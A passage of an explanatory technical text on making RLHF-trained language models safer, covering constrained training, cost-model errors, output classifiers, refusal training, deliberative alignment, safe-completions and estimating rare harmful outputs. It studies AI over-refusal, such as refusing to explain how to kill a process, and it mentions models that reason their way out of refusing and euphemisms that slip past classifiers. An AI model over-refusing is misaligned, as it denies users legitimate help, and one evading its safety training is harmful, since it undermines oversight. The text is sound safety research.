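| Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF on every measure here, and its helpfulness scores rose slightly while Safe RLHF's fell. The cost model's figures are probably too favourable to RePO, because RePO was trained against that model. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, which may also explain some of the gap between its figures and the cost model's.

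GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe. A standard language model gives every possible response some probability, so it cannot fully satisfy a limit that applies to every response.

### Limits on the worst costs

Chittepu and colleagues compare whole distributions of costs in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Their method, RAD, in effect sorts the answers of the new model and the starting model by cost and compares them rank by rank, from the safest to the most harmful. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of a model's answers do not exceed. RAD requires

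$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\}\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The weights $w$ let a developer concentrate on the most harmful answers, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The formula leaves out ranks at which the new model is worse, so it doesn't strictly prevent the worst answers from becoming more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues report that the gaps at those ranks usually approach zero by the end of training.

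In a test on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the cost model rated 55% of answers safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF, and 97% after a version of RAD that put all its weight on the worst costs. That version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so a developer comparing averages would have picked the model with more unsafe answers. The RAD version was also less helpful.

The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of prompts not used in training that are designed to provoke harmful answers. A language model judge preferred this version's answers in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

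### Limits with high confidence

An average measured on a sample of prompts may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. It holds back some of the prompts and trains the policy on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit. It then tests the trained policy on the $m$ held-back prompts and calculates an upper estimate of the average cost:

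$$U=\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $t$ depends on the confidence the developer wants. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can go back to the original model.

Suppose a model's average harm score is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and the limit is 0. At 90% confidence, a test on 1,000 prompts gives an upper estimate of about −0.1 for the average, so the model passes. If a test on 400 prompts finds the same average and standard deviation, the upper estimate is +0.14 and the model fails.

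At this confidence level, no more than 10% of the method's runs should return a model that exceeds the limit. In 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, none did. Thirty trials without a failure are only just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 10%. On a larger model, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

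HC-RLHF gives more confidence in the average, but a model with an acceptable average can still fail every time on a particular prompt. The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or that users may reword them to avoid detection.

The cost model is another weak point. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used. The training loss therefore doesn't tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful answers, so a model can pass the test even if a large share of its answers are harmful.

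*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the high-confidence approach during training. People judge whether responses are harmless. The method cautiously estimates how far the policy is from each limit and restricts the size of the next update accordingly. With high probability, every policy used to collect feedback stays within the limits.

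### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods depend on a cost model that, like a reward model, has to score responses nobody has labelled. If the cost model wrongly gives the firecracker answer a cost of −2, even a strict limit doesn't help.

The opposite mistake, marking safe answers as unsafe, makes a model less useful. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words regardless of their meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model marked as unsafe an answer that recommends calling a locksmith.

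Pandit and colleagues then had experts check a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. The experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of the 1,000 as safe. The cost model was far less accurate here than in Dai and colleagues' measurements. The new test used different prompts, including role-playing scenarios and indirect requests, which may explain part of the gap. Pandit and colleagues also appear to report the costs on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of one centred on zero, so the conversion may have contributed.

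They blame the comparisons used to train the cost model. When annotators compare two safe answers, the loss raises the cost of the slightly riskier one, and over many comparisons that cost could rise above zero. This explanation is doubtful because the loss that Dai and colleagues describe also includes two terms for the safety labels in every comparison. If both answers are safe, those terms are strong enough to keep the riskier answer's cost below zero.

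Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model directly on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. They also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. They prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if the penalty's weight is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For example, if the largest possible reward is 10, the proof requires a weight of at least 100 to keep the excess within 0.1. They chose a moderate weight by experiment, so the proof allows a larger excess for the models they trained.

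Human judges found the new model's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 comparisons and more harmful in 455. The model had both a new cost model and a new penalty, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

Training also estimates the average cost from samples, so rare failures barely change the estimate. If the firecracker answer has a cost of 3 and appears once in 100,000 attempts, it adds 0.00003 to the average. RePO would penalise it heavily, but only after the policy had produced it.

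### Blocking harmful text as the model writes

A developer can also enforce a limit after training, while the model answers a user. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a method that gives each response a safety budget. It explores several continuations, subtracts a harm score for each new piece of text from the budget, and heavily penalises any continuation that uses the budget up.

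Suppose the harm budget is 10. An answer about the dog begins with two harmless sentences that score 0, then mentions sedatives, which scores 6, and gives a dose, which scores 7. The remaining budget falls from 10 to 4 to −3, so the method steers towards a different continuation. Harm scores are never negative, so harmless sentences can't offset a harmful one, and neither can safe answers to other prompts.

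Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an ideal version of this method keeps responses within budget with probability one. This guarantee covers only harm that the cost function detects. The practical version produced safe responses 91.04% of the time with Alpaca and 100% with the final Safe RLHF model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, but moves the trade-off between reward and cost from training to text generation.

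Another option is a separate classifier that blocks harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that screens both the user's prompt and the model's answer. The output classifier checks the answer as it is generated and stops it once the estimated risk passes a threshold. In most cases, the system intervened before the user could see significant harmful information. A classifier has to run on every conversation, so the compute it uses and its false alarms matter. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore starts with a simple check of the model's internal state, then combines that check with a separate classifier in a second stage.

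Blocking has an important advantage over training when failures are rare. The model doesn't have to produce the firecracker answer during training, because the classifier checks it whenever it appears. If the model gives harmful advice once in 100,000 answers and the classifier catches 95% of it, users see it once in two million answers.

But the model itself is as likely as before to write that advice, so anyone who can run it without the classifier gets the original failure rate. This is a particular concern for models whose weights are public. Combining a trained limit with a classifier gives more protection, but if both learned from similar labels, they fail together more often than multiplying their error rates suggests. A phrase such as "a sudden acoustic deterrent by the fence" could get past both.

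## Teaching refusals and safe alternatives

Refusal training teaches the model what to write instead of a harmful answer. The training examples pair dangerous requests with replies such as "I can't help with that", which shifts probability from harmful answers to replies the developer has chosen. A classifier that blocks a harmful answer, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged and the user without a reply.

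### Why a refusal is easy to learn

Training can only penalise harmful answers that turn up. But a refusal is one short reply, and making it more likely makes everything else less likely, including answers that nobody has seen. Suppose training raises only the refusal's logit in the barking dog example, until the refusal reaches 99%. The other answers then share the remaining 1% in the same proportions as before.

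| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 15% | 99% |
| Helpful answers | 82% | 0.96% |
| Sedative or poisoned bait | 3% | 0.035% |
| Firecrackers | 0.001% | 0.00001% |

The probability of the firecracker answer falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 8.5 million, even though no labeller saw it and no reward model scored it. But the probability of the helpful answers falls by the same factor of 85, so the assistant now rarely helps someone kept awake by a dog.

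Refusals therefore make sense only for requests to which nearly every full answer would be harmful, such as "How many sleeping tablets would knock out my neighbour's dog?" The model has to tell these requests from acceptable ones, which is a much smaller problem than judging every possible response. However, its mistakes can now lead to over-refusal, which means declining an acceptable request.

Acceptable requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even an accurate model can make most of its refusals in error. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the model classifies 99% of each kind correctly, then out of a million requests it will refuse 990 dangerous ones and 9,990 acceptable ones.

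### Building the training data

Developers need examples that pair dangerous prompts with refusals, and harmless prompts that resemble them with ordinary answers. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would fit the safety data perfectly. In the dog example, the question about sleeping tablets might be paired with a refusal, and "How do I get my dog to take its tablets?" with advice about hiding them in cheese.

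In the supervised stage, the model imitates these replies. In the reinforcement stage, it writes its own replies to similar prompts, and a grader rewards it for choosing correctly whether to refuse or answer. Training directly on comparisons between replies, as DPO does, is less dependable. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make their models refuse more often, but the models refused less often than before.

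### Refusing harmless requests

Llama 2's refusal to explain how to kill a Linux process was one of several such mistakes in 2023. In an example from Lambert, the model replied that it could not explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". It then listed several tools for investigating a troublesome process, including `kill`, the command the user needed. The model could produce the right command but misclassified the request as harmful. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 made a similar mistake about Python processes.

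Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame RLHF itself for these failures. Developers decided which requests to treat as unsafe in their data, and the instructions a company gives a deployed model also affect what it refuses. Such refusals have become less common as companies focused on a narrower set of harms and researchers built tests for over-refusal.

The wording of the refusals matters too, as Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned four language models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 dangerous requests. Each version of the data paired the same dangerous requests with different replies. A typical reply in such datasets opens with a stock refusal and then gives reasons. They moved the refusal, removed it, removed the reasons or replaced the opening with something else.

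The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters then answered harmless prompts that look dangerous (XSTest and OKTest) and harmful prompts (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

| Replies to dangerous requests in training | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
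| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The model trained on the usual format refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained only on reasons explained how to do it, but still refused a request about blowing up a house.

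The polite greeting did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal, even though it declines nothing, which suggests that the damage comes largely from repetition. If every dangerous request in the data gets the same opening, the model can fit those examples by linking a few alarming words to that opening, regardless of what the user wants. This shortcut makes a stock refusal easy to learn, but it can also lead the model to refuse harmless requests that contain the same words.

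Kim and Kim tested this link directly. They added the stock refusal only to replies about requests containing a particular word, and the other replies gave only reasons. When the word was "shoot", the trained model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% for the model trained only on reasons. The effect sometimes extended beyond the chosen word. Attaching refusals to "money" cut answers to harmless questions about money from 60% to 36%, but attaching them to any of the other words also cut those answers to 42%. Each word had only 50 questions, so some of the smaller drops amount to three or four questions.

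Removing the stock refusal made the models slightly less safe. The share of MaliciousInstruct requests answered rose from 2% to 6% for the Llama model and from 0% to 6% for a Mistral model. On four tougher sets of harmful prompts, the Llama model answered an average of 20% without the stock refusal and 21% with it. Developers can apparently reduce false refusals with little loss of safety by rewriting their data.

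### How many words deep a refusal goes

The opening words of a refusal also affect what follows them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to chat models. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Google's Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

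The original Llama 2 model, before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its reply was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the original Gemma model, the same opening reduced harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write "I cannot" seldom go on to give detailed instructions, and the models had learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training therefore needs to change little more than the first few words.

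Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the original models they were trained from, one token at a time, on a set of harmful answers. The two versions' predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The size of the training updates helps to explain this. Imitation reverses the sign of a penalty, so it raises each token's logit in proportion to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. If the original model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, its later words may already have probabilities of about 95%, so the factor for each of them is only about 0.05. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, for both imitation and DPO, if the first update barely changes the later tokens, later updates barely change them either.

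During reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly every reply to a dangerous request with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so there is little to penalise. If it fails to refuse once in 1,000 attempts, that answer may be close to what it would have written before safety training.

Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples in which a reply starts to go wrong and then turns into a refusal. Ordinary data lack such examples because nobody would naturally write them. Training on them made the model differ from the original at later tokens as well, and often made refusals more robust.

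Their measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and some newer methods behave differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision before it replies. The difference from the untrained version spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. The training still acts early in the output, but it changes a judgement about the request instead of a stock phrase.

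It is not settled how far the finding extends. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for shallow safety training holds for selected models and settings, and does not establish that such training changes only style. There is also evidence that models can produce safe answers that refusal training does not elicit reliably. Wang, Qin and colleagues found in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that refusal training generalised poorly to unfamiliar kinds of harmful prompt, but that choosing the best of several answers from the same model made the output considerably safer.

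### Is there a single switch for refusal?

If models learned refusal as one simple habit, researchers might expect to find one simple mechanism for it. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported something like this. They took the average of a network's internal vectors for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a direction. Adding more of that direction to the network's state made models refuse even harmless requests.

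*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation for 11 types of refusal, using three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some types concerned safety, such as requests for help with crimes. Others concerned questions that were incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond the model's abilities, and one was over-refusal.

The directions were clearly different. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. Identical directions would be at 0 degrees and unrelated ones at 90. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or unanswerable questions.

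Adding any of the directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the models refused. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model handled exactly half of each correctly. With a strong push along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy stayed between 49% and 51.5%. A push that strong could hide subtle differences between the directions, but weaker pushes produced broadly the same trade-off.

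The style of the refusal did change. Pushing along the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the directions for safety produced warnings about harm or the law. Sparse autoencoders revealed a small core of internal features common to all the types of refusal, plus many others specific to a subject or a tone, which could explain this. Refusals of incomplete and unanswerable questions also depended partly on components that the safety direction did not capture.

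These results suggest that something close to a single dial, rather than a single switch, controls how readily a model refuses. Turning it up doesn't help the model recognise harmful requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes other research that separates recognising a harmful request from refusing it, and research that traces safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. If recognition and refusal are partly separate, training can make a model refuse more without making it better at deciding when to refuse.

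### Questions the model cannot answer

A refusal can also replace a fabrication. If a user asks what their town's bylaws say about barking dogs, and the model has never seen those bylaws, it could invent countless plausible rules, with section numbers, quiet hours and fines. A model penalised for one invention can still produce others. The answer "I don't know your town's bylaws, but the council can tell you" is correct whichever rule the model would otherwise have invented.

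Whether "I don't know" is the right reply to a factual question depends on the model as well as the question. A developer can ask a model the same question many times, compare its answers with the known one, and create an "I don't know" example only if the model is usually wrong. The same example might harm a model that can answer correctly, since it would learn to withhold the answer. And if the developer demonstrates a correct answer that the model lacks the information to give, the model may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has the information.

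Reinforcement learning needs a suitable reward. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, as it would in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics training, guessing always pays. Suppose instead that admitting ignorance scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average, so it should answer only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $c=9$ it is 90%. A higher penalty prevents more fabrications but also makes the model withhold more correct answers, which is another form of over-refusal. To avoid this, the model needs a good estimate of its own accuracy.

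Joad and colleagues' results suggest that refusing out of ignorance and refusing on safety grounds are partly linked. When they steered Gemma's activations along the direction for requests beyond its abilities, it refused 98% of harmful prompts and 97% of harmless ones. However, they changed the activations directly rather than training the model, so it is unclear whether teaching a model to admit ignorance has the same side effect.

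### Reasoning about written rules

Having the model think about a request before it replies can improve its decision about whether to refuse. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) illustrates this with the question "How can I kill a Python process?" A model trained on plain refusals declined to assist with "illegal or harmful activities". When half of the safety examples included a short reflection on the request, the model advised against killing the process. When all of them did, it recognised that the question was about programming and explained the command.

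OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a fuller version of this idea, which the company used for its o1 series of reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules. In ordinary RLHF and in *Constitutional AI*, developers use written rules only to produce labels, and the model has to infer the rules from many examples.

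The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It shows the model a safety-related prompt together with the relevant rules, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A grader that has access to the rules filters out poor examples.
3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the recorded reasoning and answers. The model now has to recall the rules from memory.
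4. It applies reinforcement learning, with rewards from a grader that can read the rules.

No person writes or labels the answers, so OpenAI can generate examples for as many prompts as it likes. The model can also learn more from the reasoning than from a stock phrase. Reasoning that checks a question about dog tablets against the rule on harming animals, for example, shows why the answer is a refusal.

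OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing harmful requests and at answering the harmless ones in XSTest. That is hard to achieve just by making a model more or less likely to refuse overall. But o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Models trained to reason about safety rules can still over-refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts before safety training. A version trained with SafePATH refused 41.2%, and one trained on STAR-1, a dataset of reasoning based on written safety policies, refused 36.4%. Further training can also undo the benefit of safety training. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026), some models could reason their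 way out of refusing after ordinary training on mathematics or code.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that the method works well for enforcing a content policy but objects to relying on it more broadly. The rules may be wrong, however carefully the model follows them. The model also helps to produce and grade its own training data, so an early misunderstanding could become more entrenched with each round. OpenAI checks the results against human judgements, which should catch errors that people can see in the answers, so the objection is strongest for errors they can't see.

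### Judging the answer instead of the request

In its original form, deliberative alignment still had the model choose between answering and refusing. This works badly when the same information can serve good and bad purposes. A question about how a sedative affects dogs might come from an owner preparing for a long journey or from an angry neighbour, and the wording may not show which.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. In one example, the earlier model o3 gave full technical details in reply to a question about igniting fireworks, but flatly refused a more suspicious-sounding question seeking the same information. Safe-completion training focuses instead on whether the response itself would help someone cause harm.

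The supervised stage follows deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless questions in full. If the rules restrict a subject without banning it, the model gives general information and leaves out the operational details. For example, the revised rules allow a broad overview of how car thieves work but not instructions. If the model can't safely help even in part, it declines, explains why and suggests an alternative. It also refuses users who say they intend to hurt someone, even if the information they request would otherwise be acceptable.

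In the reinforcement stage, one grader scores each response for safety, $s$, and another for helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A response can help by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for instance with a clear explanation and a practical alternative. The table uses invented scores to apply the formula to the question about knocking out the neighbour's dog. The last column shows a simple reward for refusing.

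| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a drug and a dose | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Names a drug but gives no dose | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Declines, explains the danger, suggests ways to reduce the noise | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1 |

A reward for refusing gives the last two answers the same score, so training doesn't favor the more useful one. When the reward is the product, the useful refusal scores highest. The four products average about 0.26, and the bare refusal scores below that, so training makes it less common.

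Multiplying the scores also prevents helpfulness from offsetting serious harm, as it could when a developer subtracted harm from helpfulness. If the safety score is 0, the reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. Helpfulness can still offset a partial violation. If a lenient grader gave the answer that names a drug a safety score of 0.9, the answer's reward would be 0.63, slightly more than that of the safe alternative. The method therefore depends on accurate grading near the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

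To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which also differ in many other ways. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times, and automated graders assessed the answers.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and left overall safety about the same for clearly benign or malicious requests. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activities. From o3 to GPT-5, the share of safe answers rose by nine percentage points for requests with unclear intent and by ten for malicious ones.

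In the controlled experiment, the average helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores at least 2. The human evaluation, which covered 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, is better evidence because reviewers compared two anonymous answers side by side and judged safety and helpfulness for themselves.

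| Human reviewers' judgement | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The failures also became less serious. In the controlled comparison, reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion model. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A model that has learned to leave out operational details may still omit some of them when it makes a mistake, whereas one that has learned only to refuse has not learned what to leave out once it starts to answer.

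*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but is meant to make it more constructive.

Judging the answer also suits the original question about the barking dog, because the request is innocent and only a few of the possible answers are harmful. Refusing would be a mistake. A safety grader could give advice about firecrackers a 0 without treating the request as harmful, but only if the policy wrote that advice during training.

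## Checking how much undesirable output remains

After training, a developer has to find out how often the model still gives undesirable responses. The average reward recorded during training is a poor test of this because models with different faults can have the same average. Suppose helpful answers about the barking dog score 2, refusals 0 and harmful answers −3. A model that refuses 5% of the time and otherwise helps averages 1.90, and so does a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time and otherwise helps. The average also reflects any errors in the reward model.

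A developer can measure how much harmful output remains by sampling answers to a set of prompts, having people or an automated judge mark each one as acceptable or harmful, and calculating the harmful share. The automated judge should not be the reward model that guided training, because that model would repeat the mistakes it made during training.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives $n$ independent answers and none of them is harmful. If its true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on $p$ with 95% confidence:

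$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 10,000 clean answers, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 harmful answers per million. One harmful answer among the $n$ raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. If the judge detects only 80% of harmful answers, the limit after a test in which it finds none is $3.75/n$.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to the prompts in the test. A developer who samples 100 answers to each of 100 prompts has 10,000 answers but has tested only 100 prompts. If some prompts lead to failures and others don't, finding no failures in this test shows only that less than about 3% of all prompts lead to them.

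Many safety tests take just one answer per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can miss in five models with safety training. Each model answered each of 313 harmful requests once, choosing the most likely token at each step, and then 10,000 times with sampling. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

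| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be errors by the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The judge can't have erred that often on every model's answers, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo, but it may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

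### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) named this problem low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They point out that a test with no failures can't distinguish a failure probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

One solution is importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where the failure is common and then corrects for the difference. Let $q$ be an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and let $h(y)$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate of the original model $\pi$ is

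$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

For example, suppose the original model recommends firecrackers once in 100,000 answers and the altered model does so once in ten. Each firecracker answer from the altered model then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. About 50 of 500 sampled answers will recommend firecrackers, which adds up to 0.005 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. A developer sampling from the original model instead would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one that recommends firecrackers.

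Wu and Hilton varied the model's input instead of its output. They fed random text to small models with one to four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. To find the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, and both beat ordinary sampling.

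However, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events, while the best of the earlier activation methods tended to overestimate them. The paper's own method reaches a rare event through a series of easier steps. For instance, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a billion. This method was usually more accurate, but the earlier activation method scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. That scoring suits decisions about releasing a model, where the worst mistake is to estimate a real danger's probability as zero.

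Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often models give harmful answers. They made each model less safe by shifting its internal state away from refusal. To keep the text close to what the original model might write, they could also blend the altered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They needed about 500 samples to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

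They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. Some rewordings changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was just under one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, which asked for the same thing. A developer who sampled 10,000 answers using only the original wording would probably have seen no harmful ones.

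Importance sampling can fail if the altered model rarely produces a kind of undesirable response that the original sometimes produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. If the altered model often recommends firecrackers but almost never "a sudden acoustic deterrent by the fence", the estimate will usually omit the euphemism and be too low.

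Angell and colleagues also needed examples of harmful answers to build and tune the altered model. Yang and colleagues do not need such examples because they train the altered model on a substitute signal that measures whether it is getting closer to the event, even before the event occurs. During training, they check whether a few samples are starting to dominate the estimate. If so, they keep the altered model closer to the original.

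The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For a typical event rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates made from 128 samples of the smaller model's altered version were within a factor of 16 of the true probability. An event with a true probability of one in 100 million might therefore get an estimate anywhere between one in 6 million and one in 1.6 billion, which is imprecise but far more useful than an estimate of zero. The researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could check independently, which is much harder for harmful advice.

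### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be once the model has many more users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small test. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, take the ten riskiest prompts and extrapolate. If $p_n$ is the highest risk to expect among $n$ prompts, their method assumes that

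$$-\log p_n\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from the ten riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts leads to harmful advice once in 100 million answers, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in a million. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will fail about once in 30,000 answers, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 2,400.

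Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the observed result. The next table shows the average error, in orders of magnitude, across a wider range of tests. An error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a single bell-shaped curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

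| Forecast | Extrapolation from riskiest prompts | Curve fitted to all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold (1,000 test prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Those forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very wrong. Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the other method.

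Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword for each substance. This takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. A test for "throw firecrackers over the fence" would miss "toss a few bangers into next door's garden". In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time.

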